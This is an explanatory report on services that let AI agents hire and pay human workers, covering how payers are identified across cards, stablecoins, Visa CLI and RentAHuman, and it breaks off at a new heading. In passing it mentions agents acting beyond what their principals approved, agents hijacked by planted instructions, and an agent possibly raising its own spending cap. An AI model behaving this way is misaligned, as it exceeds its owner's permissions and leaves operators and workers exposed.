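# Payment services that let AI agents pay human workers directly

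## The path of a payment from an AI agent to a worker

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. It can send emails, but it needs a person for physical tasks such as queuing at a post office, and that person will expect to be paid. Several online services now let agents find, hire and pay people. One of them, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026. Its early tasks, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, included collecting a registered package from a post office, for payment in crypto tokens tied to the dollar. Agents can also use ordinary freelance sites. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes that agents might commit through hired people, names Fiverr and Upwork as sites where an agent can message workers, fill in forms and send the final payment.

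When one person hires another, it is usually clear who paid, but this is less certain when the payer is an AI agent. The payment rail, the system that moves money from payer to recipient, has a large effect on whether anyone can identify the person or company behind the agent and on what the worker must show before the money arrives. The rail can be a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain (a shared public ledger that many computers keep).

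### Five parties and what each can see

Besides the agent and the worker, a payment involves three other parties. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and would ordinarily answer for it. The platform is the service where the agent posts the task and the worker finds it. A payment processor, such as Stripe, or a wallet provider handles the money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* treats the arrangement as a chain of delegation, in which the human user hands a task to the agent, which hands it on to the worker. Money and instructions pass down the chain, but with little information about the user.

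An agent usually connects to a platform with an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a service without a person at the screen. Some platforms also let agents connect through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which Canton (2026) describes in *Who told the agent it could spend?* as a common protocol for connecting agents to outside data and services. Through MCP, the model can post a task or approve a payment by calling a tool, just as it would to search the web or read a file.

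The platform therefore receives a key, the text of the task, the worker's proof, and whatever name and address came with the registration. Registration can require very little, such as the agent name and contact email required by HumanPing, another service that lets agents hire people, according to its *REST API Reference*. The platform also can't tell from the key whether a person or a program is using it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), a study of task postings on RentAHuman, points out that a person can use an API key by hand or supervise an MCP connection, and that an automated browser can pass for a person. The processor has the payer's card and the worker's bank details, which the platform may never hold. CarbonSkills, a small task service, for example, leaves all card data with Stripe.

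The worker has the least information of anyone in the transaction. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman get a task description but not the task's purpose, and cannot reliably tell whether the employer is a human, an agent or an automated pipeline. The agent can look up the worker's skills, location, hourly rate and crypto wallet address.

### Four checkpoints

Somebody could ask for identification or stop the payment at four points: when the payer's account is opened, when it is funded, when the money is released after proof of work, and when the worker cashes out.

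Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* describes the conventional way to open an account, which is to register, add a payment method, and obtain an API key. At this stage the platform can ask who the customer is and refuse the account, and it can revoke the key later. A thorough check of the customer's identity, usually against an official document, is called KYC ("know your customer"). For companies, it also covers the owners. Stripe's *Europe verification updates for connected accounts* lists identity verification, legal entity verification, and verification of directors and ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business.

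Crypto changes this checkpoint because a wallet can replace the account. A wallet stores a private key, the passcode that authorises transactions, rather than the money itself. Other people send funds to the matching public key. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, compares the private key to a password and the public key to an email address. In a self-custodial wallet, the user alone controls the private key, and no company has to approve opening the wallet. In a custodial account, a company such as an exchange holds the money and can identify the customer and limit or freeze the account. Some arrangements fall between the two. *x402 agent*, by the wallet company Fireblocks, describes one in which the AI agent never has the keys and must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, so it can spend only what its owner has allowed.

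At the funding checkpoint, a card payer depends on the bank that issued the card, which has a record of the account holder and can decline the charge. A crypto payer normally uses a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The main ones are USDC and USDT. Someone who buys stablecoins from an exchange must pass whatever identity check it applies, while someone who receives them from another self-custodial wallet may face no check. The reasons are both legal and technical, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Those standards generally place duties on intermediaries, and a transfer between two self-custodial wallets has no intermediary. Stablecoin issuers can still see every transfer of their token on a public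 blockchain, and they can often stop a payment by blocking an address or freezing the tokens in it, even without knowing whose address it is.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a report by the crypto firm Keyrock that counted 176 million blockchain transactions by agents between May 2025 and April 2026, 98.6% of them in USDC. They totaled $73 million, an average of about 41 cents each. Three quarters were below 30 cents, the level under which fees make card payments uneconomic. A $40 errand is far above that level, so the cost argument for stablecoins hardly applies to it. Because most of the counted payments are tiny, the figures don't indicate how often agents pay people. They also cover only blockchain transactions, so they can't be used to compare stablecoins with cards.

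The payment is usually held in escrow. A platform, a processor or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) sets the money aside and releases it to the worker when the payer's side approves the work. The AI agent itself can give this approval. The platform KlawWorker releases funds when the agent approves, and a Russian service listed in the directory Glama lets the agent approve the work, request a revision or reject it. On CarbonSkills, the worker is paid automatically if the requester has not responded after 24 hours. A platform could ask for identification at this point, but the decision to release the money depends on proof that the work was done. The payer's side can withhold the money by rejecting that proof, and so can a platform that rules on disputes.

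Workers face identity checks when they cash out. A payment processor cashes them out through a payout, which Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts* defines as a transfer to an external account, usually at a bank. May's *Stripe Identity Verification Requirements*, a help page for workers on the eShyft app, says Stripe first asks for the worker's full legal name, date of birth, home address and, usually, the last four digits of their Social Security number. If the automatic check fails, Stripe may ask for a photo of a driver's licence or passport. A stablecoin can reach the worker's wallet without these checks. To get ordinary money, the worker needs an off-ramp, a service that turns crypto into a bank balance, a card balance or cash, and the off-ramp can refuse the trade unless the worker proves their identity. A worker who keeps the stablecoins or spends them directly may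 never have to do so.

### Three grades of payer check

A platform can require a passport from the worker who fetches a parcel but know the customer only by an email address. How strictly a platform checks payers' identities therefore needs a separate scale from how strictly it checks workers'.

- Direct payer check: the platform or its payment processor establishes who the person or company behind the payment is.
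- Indirect payer check: the platform does not identify the payer, but a bank, card issuer or exchange that supplied the money has identified its own customer.
- No payer check: someone can obtain both the account and the money without anyone establishing a person's identity.

The last definition applies only if both conditions are met. A service that opens accounts with just an email address but accepts only cards still has an indirect check if the card issuer knows who the cardholder is. An advertisement that promises registration without a login is therefore not enough to determine a service's grade.

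Stripe verifies what it calls connected accounts, which in a task marketplace typically belong to the people who receive money. On CarbonSkills, the worker must pass Stripe's verification, while the requester supplies a card. A platform's use of Stripe therefore does not mean that the requester has been checked directly. Stripe also warns platforms not to rely on its verification to meet any KYC duties of their own.

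With an indirect check, an investigator has to match the card issuer's record of the customer with the platform's record of the task, because neither company has both. This identifies the cardholder, who may or may not be the agent's operator.

### No owner, unknown owner, unapproved payment

Three easily confused situations call for different evidence. An agent may have no operator, meaning that no person or company runs it or would answer for it. It may have an operator whom the platform cannot identify. Or the platform may know who operates the agent, but the operator never approved this payment.

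Unapproved payments are a problem of permissions. Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a set-up page for customers who want to connect Sazabi's agent to the marketplace, lists funding escrow and releasing payments among the things the agent can do with a stored API key. Customers can switch the agent to read-only. Sazabi knows who its customers are, but one who leaves payments enabled may still get an unexpected bill. Canton proposes that the wallet check the amount, the recipient and a spending policy before it pays, and perhaps that an app ask a person for approval. These limits do not identify an unknown operator. A passport check at registration can do that, but it does not stop an agent from making payments its owner did not approve.

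A platform cannot tell an agent with no operator from one whose operator is unknown, because both leave a key, a display name and a funded account. Mehta and Deshkumar consider three cases, all of which involve a person, and do not include an agent without an owner. The first is a human who uses automation for abuse, for which they have direct evidence. The second is an agent that acts within the scope its principal granted but in ways the principal did not approve. Their evidence for this is suggestive, and they could not rule out that a human was in control. The third is an agent that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions, which they did not observe.

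If a service does not check payers, an ownerless agent could pay a worker through it. The platform's records will rarely show whether any agent has done so, because a person who likes privacy leaves the same records.

### A $40 parcel pickup, paid two ways

Suppose an agent wants a parcel collected and will pay $40. RentAHuman's set-up notes, which Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces, give a similar example of a $35 post office pickup that requires a worker with valid ID.

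The first example is a card payment on terms like those of CarbonSkills. The operator registers an account and attaches a card, and the agent posts a $40 task to collect a parcel. CarbonSkills adds a 10% fee for the requester, so the card is charged $44, which Stripe holds. The worker collects the parcel and sends a photograph. Once the agent approves it or 24 hours pass, the worker, who has passed Stripe's verification, receives the full $40 in a bank account. The card provides an indirect check on the payer, assuming its issuer knows the cardholder.

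The agent could also pay for the same job from a self-custodial wallet. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Agent API Reference* documents one service on which an agent can create a task for a human and lock USDC in an escrow contract on Base, a blockchain, until the contract's rules release it. The agent could instead send the $40 straight to the worker's wallet, without escrow and with more risk for one side or the other. The grade depends on where the USDC came from. If the operator bought it at an exchange that identifies its customers, there is an indirect payer check. If nobody along the way established a person's identity and the platform did not ask for it, there is no payer check.

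| Checkpoint | Card to bank account | Wallet to wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the payer's account | The platform has a name, an email address and a key, which may or may not be the operator's own. | A wallet address exists. No company need have a name for its holder. |
| Funding | The issuer knows the cardholder. The processor has the card details. The platform learns that the charge went through. | Anyone can see the balance and the address that sent it. An exchange knows the buyer, if the USDC came from one. |
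| Release | The platform has the task, the proof and the worker's profile. The worker has the task and a display name. Neither can tell whether a person or the agent approved. | The blockchain shows addresses, amount and time. The agent has the proof and the worker's address. The worker sees where the money came from, but no name. |
| Cash-out | The processor knows the worker's legal name, birth date and home address. The bank knows its customer. | Nobody need know the worker's name while the USDC stays in the wallet. An off-ramp that checks its customers learns it on a sale. |

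If the payment is made by card, the card issuer, the processor and the platform can each stop the money before it reaches the worker. Once USDC is in the worker's wallet, only USDC's issuer can freeze it, although an off-ramp can still refuse to exchange it. With either method, the worker may have to show ID at the post office counter, which protects the parcel but provides no information about the payer.

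### Documented, tested, unknown

Much of the information about these services comes from the companies that run them. A claim counts as documented if it appears in a service's terms, help pages or technical reference, tested if someone has tried what it describes and published the result, and unknown if neither is true.

A payment service may not work as documented. Glama's *Pay Humans*, a directory entry for a service that offers agents expert help, advertises instant registration with $50 of free credit and no login, credit card or approval process. The same entry lists the server's status as "Unhealthy". Although the advertisement is good evidence of what the company means to offer, it does little to show that an agent could have paid anyone through the service that day.

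*When AI Agents Hired Me* relays reporting by the magazine WIRED that, in RentAHuman's first weeks, the site's option for bank payouts through Stripe produced errors and only crypto wallets worked. The company may have fixed this since. In a test by Mehta and Deshkumar, one of them followed an Instagram page as a small job on the site and sent in a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application and no money came. This was a single job, so it does not establish that the platform fails to pay.

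When a service's documents do not mention identity checks, the right entry is "unknown" rather than "no payer check". A company may ask for a passport only when an account looks suspicious or a sum grows large, and it has good reason not to publish what triggers the check. Stripe's requirements for connected accounts, for example, depend partly on the account's risk level.

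## How a paying agent gets an account and money, and who is identified

To pay a worker, an agent needs a platform account or a wallet with money in it. The account and the money often come from different companies, and one company may have a person's name while the other has only an email address or a string of characters.

### What each kind of registration proves

In the simplest arrangement, a program registers itself. On HumanPing, for example, it sends a request with an agent name and a contact address, and receives an API key. Registration proves only that something sent a valid request. The sender can enter any name, and the service doesn't know whether the address works unless it sends a message there.

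Many services email a one-time code, which confirms that whoever returns it could read that mailbox at that moment. Software can do this too, so the code does not show that a person was present, let alone which person.

Other services ask for no name and identify the agent by a key pair, like the one behind a crypto wallet. To sign a message, the agent runs its private key and the message through an algorithm that produces a short string called a signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if someone changes the message, and it is practically impossible to produce a signature that passes without the private key. If two messages pass the check with the same public key, they therefore came from the same key holder.

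The check does not show who the holder is. One person can have many keys, and several programs can share one. Still, a worker who was paid under a key last month has some reason to expect payment under the same key this month. Crypto wallets give the same limited assurance, because a payment from a wallet is a message signed with the wallet's private key.

An agent can also register through an account that a person already has elsewhere, and the payment service then relies on whatever check that account involved. Visa CLI, a payment tool for agents from the card network Visa, started with a login that proved control of a GitHub account. The Block's *Visa Crypto Labs rolls out command line tool for AI bot payments* (2026) dates the tool's first test version to March 2026. The Defiant's *Visa Bets on Agentic Commerce With CLI Payment Tool for AI Agents* reports that users requested access by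 logging in with GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

Cypher's *Agent Pay* describes a stricter arrangement, in which a human must open the account, complete KYC, load the wallet and set spending caps before giving the agent a token. Cypher then issues the agent a virtual card. Cypher can identify the person who provided the token, but a task platform that accepts the card can't see who that person is.

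If the operator is a company, the payment service may verify the business, a process known as KYB ("know your business"). MPCVault, a crypto wallet for teams, requires this before it issues cards. The company submits documents and pays a $10 verification fee. Once approved, it can load its card account with USDC. A company check establishes which business holds the account and sometimes who owns it, but not which employee started a particular agent or whether anyone at the company knew about a particular payment.

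### Sources of money and their grades

The table grades five sources of money, assuming the task platform does not identify the payer itself. If the platform does, the check is direct for all five sources.

| Source of the agent's money | Who has identified the payer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bank card | The bank that issued it | Indirect |
| Prepaid card | The issuer, for some cards only | Indirect if the issuer identified the holder; otherwise the money provides no check |
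| Balance at an exchange | The exchange, if it identifies its customers | Indirect if it does |
| Self-custodial wallet filled by the operator | The exchange where the operator bought the tokens, if there was one and it checked | Indirect, or none |
| Money the agent has earned | Possibly nobody, since the money came from the agent's customers | Depends on what the agent's own account required |

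A bank card's issuer knows who the cardholder is, but the person who connects the card to an agent could be someone else. Services that let agents use saved cards handle this differently. Crossmint's *Verify a Card* describes a one-time step in which the user enters an emailed code and creates a passkey, a credential stored on the user's device. After that, the user can authorise further permissions with the passkey alone. The emailed code proves that the user controls a mailbox, but it connects them to the issuer's record only if the issuer has the same address on file. In Visa's example of its own service for shopping agents, the customer makes that connection by verifying her identity with her card issuer before she creates the passkey.

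Some virtual cards for agents draw on crypto. MoonPay's *MoonAgents Card* describes one whose user creates a wallet, completes verification and adds funds, all from the command line. An agent can watch the stablecoin balance and top up the card when it runs low. Somebody has passed a check before the agent can spend the stablecoins by card, even if their source is unknown. The grade therefore depends on both where the money started and which company handled it last.

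Prepaid cards are harder to grade because identity rules depend on what the card can do. In the United States, the Treasury's 2011 prepaid access rule requires providers of prepaid programmes to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The rule exempts some products, including cards limited to $1,000 that cannot send money abroad, transfer it to another user or take new funds from outside the banking system. In 2016, US bank regulators added that a bank must identify the holder of a general-purpose prepaid card if the holder can reload it or use it to borrow. In the European Union, a 2018 directive allows member states to waive some checks on cards that hold up to €150, but not for online payments above €50. A new EU regulation replaces these rules in July 2027.

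A reloadable card in the holder's name can provide the same indirect identity check as a debit card, but a fixed-value gift card may have no named holder. A platform that sees only that the charge succeeded may not know which kind of card was used.

Visa treats prepaid cards differently in two products. According to its requirements for developers, its service for shopping agents accepts credit, debit and prepaid cards that meet its technical criteria. Developers also need a Business Identifier from Visa and must register with the Visa Agent Registry Service, so Visa knows which company it is dealing with even if it learns little from the card. The current version of Visa CLI excludes prepaid cards. In Visa CLI, the card links the agent to a person, which would be a good reason to exclude cards without a named holder. There may be other reasons, since Visa CLI also excludes corporate cards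 and cards from JPMorgan Chase.

### Visa CLI: a card that identifies but does not pay

Visa announced the current version of Visa CLI on November 22, 2026, as an experiment for approved US users. The Block's *Visa launches experimental AI agent wallet for eligible US users* (2026) describes Visa CLI's purpose as letting people verify their agents and earn money from tasks the agents complete.

*Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a cardholder connects an agent. The cardholder enters the card details in a separate vault, which sends Visa a token in place of the card number. The cardholder then completes a one-time-code check with the bank. Finally, Visa adds the agent's public signing key to its Agent Directory. Each agent has its own key and spending limits. Faisal gives the maximum as 25 agents per account, while CryptoPotato's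 *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD* gives it as 25 per card.

The agent pays from a balance in OUSD (Open USD) rather than from the card. OUSD is a dollar stablecoin that the Stripe-owned company Bridge issues. Only the owner can add or withdraw funds. An indirect check normally identifies the payer through the source of the money. With Visa CLI, the bank knows who registered the agent, but the OUSD may have come from somewhere else or from the agent's own work. "Indirect" is still the closest grade, because registering an agent requires a card from a bank that knows its customer.

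#### What a business can confirm

A business checks a registered agent through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa introduced with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in October 2025 for secure communication between agents and merchants (Visa, 2025). The agent signs its requests. According to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* (2025), a request can include the agent's intent to look at or buy a specific product, an indication of whether the consumer already has an account with the merchant, and payment data.

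Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the project's public description, lists a timestamp, a session identifier, a key identifier and an algorithm identifier as parts of the signature. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant uses the details of the request to rebuild the text that the agent signed, then checks the signature against the agent's public key. The timestamp and session identifier let the merchant reject a copy of an old request.

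A valid signature shows that the holder of a registered key sent the request recently and that nobody altered it on the way. If the agent was registered through Visa CLI, the business can also infer that somebody passed a bank's check on a personal US Visa card. None of this requires or reveals the cardholder's name.

Listings in the directory may not all rest on the same evidence. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reported that, at launch, Visa vetted agents for trust and reliability before giving them a signing key. Visa CLI bases an agent's registration on its owner's card. For a business that wants to know whether an agent is reliable, the card check does not replace the earlier vetting.

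#### What the card check leaves open

Faisal reports that Visa says the card verification is not KYC, business verification or sanctions screening, and does not establish the quality of an agent's work. iProUP's *Visa prueba ahora una cartera para verificar agentes de IA* notes that Visa does not present the check as a universal certification of identity or a replacement for task marketplaces' controls. Boursorama's *Visa veut faire travailler votre agent IA contre des stablecoins* describes a more ambitious aim of using Visa's nearly five billion payment credentials to link each agent to an accountable individual.

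These descriptions are compatible if "link" means that a bank can identify the cardholder. The cardholder may still not be the operator in the full sense. Because Visa CLI accepts only personal cards, if an employee registers an agent for an employer, the bank's records would list the employee as a private individual and omit the employer.

Registration also doesn't show who approved a particular payment. According to CryptoPotato, an agent in Visa CLI by default asks its owner before every payment and cannot raise its own spending limit. This protects the owner more than the recipient, because the four parts of the signature listed above show when the agent signed and with which key, but not whether a person agreed to the amount. Visa says its protocol lets a merchant verify that an agent has the user's permission to act, but this general permission doesn't show that the user approved a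 specific payment, such as $40 to a particular worker.

Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?*, a legal commentary on agent payments in general, illustrates the difference with a consumer who asks an assistant for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. The consumer authorised the agent to shop, but in a dispute it would be difficult to prove what that authorisation covered. A separate confirmation of each instruction would help. Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* describes a card service that checks the consumer when the card is enrolled and again for the purchase instruction. The second check leaves evidence closer to the payment.

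#### Who can use it, and on which side

Visa CLI does not yet solve the problem of unknown payers in general, because access is by invitation and the card must come from a US bank that can complete the check. To illustrate the launch, Cuy Sheffield, head of Visa Crypto Labs, described a Kansas City company that posts a $10 task for a video advertisement and a student in Mumbai who takes it. Under the current limits, the student would need a US Visa card to verify an agent.

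The check also applies mainly to agents that get paid. The Block found more than 25 open tasks for verified agents on the marketplace Taskmarket, with rewards of 10 to 50 OUSD. Those tasks require verification of the agent that does the work, which doesn't identify whoever posted them. The same directory could identify agents that pay, and Visa plans to extend the system to other platforms, but a marketplace would have to require its buyers to register too.

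### A developer wallet without a bank's code

Circle, which issues USDC, also offers wallets that developers can connect to agents. Circle's *Custom policies* explains how to cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm a change to these caps. If nobody has set a cap for a blockchain, the default is 100 USDC a month.

Visa CLI and Circle both use a one-time code. In Visa CLI, the code comes from a bank that has a customer record. Circle sends its code to the email address for the agent's session, so the code shows only that whoever wants to change the spending limit can read that mailbox. This stops the agent from raising its own limit if it cannot read the mailbox, but it does not establish the owner's name. To grade a payment from a Circle wallet, one would need to know what Circle required when the owner opened it and where the USDC came from.

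### Does an agent's money always lead to an identified person?

Weak registration would matter much less if all money had an identified source. There is an argument that it does. Software begins with no money, so somebody must give an agent its first funds. Ordinary money can reach a card or a blockchain only through a company such as a bank, card issuer, exchange or stablecoin issuer, and these companies identify their customers. Each later transfer leaves a record, so an investigator can work backwards from the worker's $40 to a company that has a name on file.

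This is largely right for bank cards. A card payment has one issuer and the issuer has a cardholder, so the chain is short. Prepaid cards without a named holder are an exception.

The argument also partly applies to stablecoins. An issuer creates new tokens in exchange for dollars, which normally arrive through a bank, so the first holder of each token should be an identified customer. But that customer may have no connection with the agent that spends the token a year and many transfers later. The argument shows that someone identified once held the money, but identifying the payer would also require showing that this person runs the agent, or at least knows who does.

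When an agent spends money it has earned, tracing the money may not identify the agent's operator. Suppose a company buys OUSD from an exchange that checks its identity and pays an agent to compose music. The agent then uses the OUSD to pay a courier. The money can be traced to the company, but the company is the agent's customer and may know nothing about the agent's operator. Visa CLI partly solves this problem, because the agent that earns the money is linked to a cardholder. If an agent earns money into a wallet without such a link, its operator remains unidentified even though the source of the money is known.

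Donations create the same problem. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send tokens to it without the holder's consent. An exchange may be able to name the donor, but sending money because an agent seemed amusing or useful does not make the donor responsible for the errands the agent pays for.

If the funds were stolen, the last identified holder may be the victim, who never intended to pay anyone, so an investigator who stopped at that name would have the wrong person. The records can still help to show that a theft took place and where the money went next.

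Chains of self-custodial wallets also weaken the argument, because transfers between them don't pass through an intermediary that could identify the holders. A transfer looks the same on the ledger whether it pays someone new or moves money between one person's own wallets. The longer the chain, the less the first buyer's identity reveals about the current holder.

The usual reply is that a public blockchain, unlike cash, keeps a permanent record of every one of these transfers. Investigators can follow the tokens from wallet to wallet, and if any of the wallets has dealt with an exchange that identifies its customers, they can ask the exchange for a name. They can do this long after the payment, so a wallet that seemed anonymous at first may become identifiable months later, when its holder sells some tokens through such an exchange.

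This is a good reply to the claim that stablecoin payments are untraceable, but a weaker defence of the claim that every payer is identified. A ledger records addresses, so the operator stays unknown unless a company or person along the chain of transfers knows who an address belongs to. Even then, the name becomes available only after an investigation. The worker deciding whether to collect a parcel doesn't have it, and few authorities will trace a $40 payment unless it is part of something larger.

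Tracing a payment can also reveal more about the worker than about the agent. A worker who wants to pay rent will probably need an off-ramp, which may ask for identification. An agent that earns and spends its money on the blockchain may never need one. An investigator who starts from the payment could then identify the worker who collected the parcel well before finding anyone behind the agent that ordered it.

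## RentAHuman: registration, escrow and payout

RentAHuman is the best-known service for agents that hire people. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built the first version with AI coding tools in a day and a half. He opened it on February 1, 2026, with Patricia Tani, whom he had met at the University of British Columbia, according to Becher (2026) in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. ForkLog's *AI Agents Can Now Hire Humans via New Platform* identifies Liteplo as the developer behind two crypto projects, Uma Protocol and Across Protocol. His crypto background may help explain why workers at first needed a crypto wallet to get paid.

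By the next morning 130 people had offered their services, and by mid-March the company counted almost 600,000. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who had signed up himself, gave the platform's figure as more than 776,000. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles. Profiles are free to create, so neither figure shows how many people are looking for work there.

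RentAHuman later joined the Spring 2026 batch of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Y Combinator's page *RentAHuman* lists a team of three in San Francisco, with Liteplo as the only active founder. In its pitch there, the company describes data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

### Connecting and registering

An operator can install RentAHuman's MCP server, a small program that runs alongside the agent, or use the copy that RentAHuman hosts, as Sazabi does. A developer can also write software that sends requests to the site through its REST API. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman's server gives each account ID a prefix that depends on whether the owner logged in through MCP, the API or the website. The company therefore knows which channel a task came through, but not whether a person was behind it.

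Each installation of the MCP server creates a key pair and derives the agent's ID from the public key. As with any key pair, this shows only that the same key holder has returned, although the package listing on Pkg Stats claims that it makes impersonation impossible. An agent can create several identities, each with its own keys, and switch between them or delete them. An agent that loses its private key loses access to that identity's tasks and conversations.

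During set-up, the listing offers two ways to get an account:

- **Self-registration:** the agent gives a name and an email address and immediately receives an API key. It needs neither a Google login nor a human operator.
- **Pairing:** the agent requests a short code, which its operator enters on RentAHuman's account page. The agent keeps asking whether this has happened and saves the API key once it has.

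Pairing links an agent's account to a person's account, but it doesn't necessarily give RentAHuman that person's name. Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI* describes how its reporter opened a worker's account in the first week with a Gmail login and filled in the name and other details herself. If operators sign in the same way, a pairing code shows that someone with a Google account agreed to link the agent. An investigator could then ask Google about the account, but pairing is not a KYC check.

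### Can a self-registered agent fund escrow?

The documents conflict even on what a self-registered agent can do before it pays anyone. The package listing presents self-registration as the fastest option, then moves to searches, messages and job postings with no step in between. According to ClawKit's *rentahuman*, a registry entry for an add-on published under Liteplo's name, an agent can only browse until it is paired, and can't post tasks or message workers.

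The two pages may describe different versions of the rules. The ClawKit entry is dated May 1, 2026, and the package listing covers version 1.12.0 of the MCP server. One tool in that version lets an agent check whether its account is paired and verified, and which actions it can perform. This suggests that permissions differ between accounts, but the only specific restriction the listing gives is that an account must be verified before it can create additional API keys.

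When an agent on a standard account hires someone, it receives a link to Stripe Checkout, a payment page that Stripe runs. According to the listing for booked appointments, one type of hire, the operator pays on this page. The company therefore seems to expect a person to take part in the payment, even if the agent registered without one.

The agent's operator is expected to provide a means of payment at checkout, but the listing does not mention any check that the payer is the operator. An agent with its own virtual card might therefore be able to complete checkout, though the card issuer would still know who opened the card account.

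An operator could presumably also pay just once, by funding a RentAHuman wallet and leaving the agent to hire people from the balance. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile by a consultancy that catalogues programming interfaces, describes a wallet with spending controls. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Wallet API* adds that the wallet can top itself up.

It is unknown whether a self-registered agent can fund escrow without a linked person. The package listing does not make pairing a condition of payment, but it also contains no confirmation that an unpaired agent can pay. The people who published accounts of trying the site used it as workers, so their reports don't show whether this is possible.

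### From the task to the release of payment

An agent can search for workers by name, skill and hourly rate, read their reviews and message them before it offers a job. It can then hire someone in four ways:

- **Open bounty:** the agent posts a task, workers apply, and the agent accepts one or more of them. A single bounty can have up to 500 places.
- **Personal bounty:** the agent offers a task to one worker, usually after they have agreed terms in a conversation.
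- **Direct rental:** one command creates the task and assigns the worker.
- **Service booking:** the agent picks a free slot in a worker's calendar, and the operator pays to confirm it.

The REST API uses a fifth term, "booking", which can be confusing. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Bookings API* lists operations to create, read and update bookings, but none to pay for them. According to the package listing, a direct booking made with a valid API key is confirmed immediately. "Confirmed" here may mean only that the booking exists, whereas a service booking needs payment first.

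RentAHuman can also be set to notify the agent's software whenever a worker applies or sends a message. The agent can then run a whole hiring round without anyone watching the site.

The worker then does the job and submits proof, which the agent reviews. According to Becher, the proof is typically a photograph with a timestamp or location data. The package listing doesn't include a separate tool for releasing payment, but Sazabi's page lists this as something its agent can do. If the agent does nothing, RentAHuman can still pay the worker automatically. In the listing's example of a personal bounty with a deadline of April 1, it does so on April 3. Automatic payment protects the worker if the agent stops running, but it also means that a payment doesn't prove that a person or software checked the work.

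#### When escrow does not protect the worker

The protection that escrow provides on RentAHuman depends on when the payer deposits the money, although the homepage describes escrow as a general feature of the site. For a personal bounty on a standard account, the payer deposits the money through Stripe before the work begins. For an open bounty, the package listing does not specify whether the poster must pay when posting the task, when accepting an applicant or later.

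Mehta and Deshkumar identify a weakness at this point, which they call "engage-then-ghost". A worker performs the task as part of an application, and the poster gets what it wanted but never accepts anyone, so it never owes payment. Their evidence is their own unpaid Instagram job and status data consistent with this pattern.

Bounties that collect photographs, videos or documents seem especially exposed to non-payment, because the poster can have workers upload their files immediately instead of writing an application. The poster then has the finished work before accepting the worker. This is a reasonable way to save time if escrow already holds the money, but otherwise the worker has given away the files for a chance of payment. The researchers proposed a lock that would stop posters from closing a task after people had applied unless they paid or formally rejected the applicants. The listing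 for version 1.12.0 does not describe such a lock.

Companies with enterprise accounts can skip the deposit and pay after they confirm that the work is complete. The listing still presents personal bounties as a hire "with guaranteed payment". When a company skips the deposit, no money is set aside, so the guarantee must depend on the company's promise or on RentAHuman's willingness to cover the cost.

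### Card or USDC

Card payment through Stripe is the better documented method. The package listing describes it for personal bounties and direct rentals, and JURIST's lawyer saw card and bank-transfer options on the payment page in July.

Of these sources, only API Evangelist's profile describes USDC as a way to fund escrow. API Evangelist compiles its profiles from companies' public material, so the claim probably comes from something RentAHuman published. But the profile does not specify which blockchain the payer would use, whether a self-registered agent may pay this way, or who controls the tokens while the worker does the job. If RentAHuman holds them, it can refund or freeze the money as it chooses, whereas a smart contract would limit the company to what the contract allows.

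Mehta and Deshkumar found a few tasks in February with prices in USDC, bitcoin or ether. This does not confirm that posters could put those tokens in escrow, because a poster can quote a price in one currency and pay in another.

Someone who pays by card can usually dispute the charge with the card issuer, even if RentAHuman has already ruled against them. There is no such procedure for a completed USDC transfer, so the payer must rely on whoever controls the escrow or on the worker's goodwill for a refund.

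### Spending limits, fees and disputes

RentAHuman's wallet lets a poster set an alert, a spending cap and an automatic top-up. The poster can set each amount as high as $100,000 or remove it. The wallet also produces a report on past spending.

How well the cap restrains an agent depends on whether the agent can raise it. In Visa CLI, an agent cannot raise its own limit. On RentAHuman, a program can change the controls through the same API that reads them, and API Evangelist's description does not specify whether an agent's own key is enough. If it is, the cap guards against accidental overspending, but an agent could raise it to spend more. API Evangelist also marks one of the nine operations in RentAHuman's API as needing a human in the loop, but this is the consultancy's recommendation to agent developers, not evidence that RentAHuman asks for a person's approval.

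Becher reports that RentAHuman charges customers no subscription and takes a cut of every completed payout, but does not give the percentage. If the cut comes out of the worker's share, a person who collects a parcel for $40 receives less than $40, unlike on CarbonSkills.

An agent can open a dispute over the work on any escrow by filing a complaint category and a description. This stops the automatic release and freezes the money until a RentAHuman administrator reviews the case. In the package listing's example, the agent had ordered product photographs at least 3,000 pixels wide on a white background and received small ones with distracting backgrounds. No person on the payer's side has to take part, so an agent can hold up a worker's pay on its own, but it cannot decide the outcome.

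The listing does not set a time limit for the administrator's decision or explain how the worker can reply. It includes a tool for cancelling a bounty but does not specify what happens to money already in escrow, so the refund rules are unknown for both card and USDC payments.

### From wallets to bank accounts

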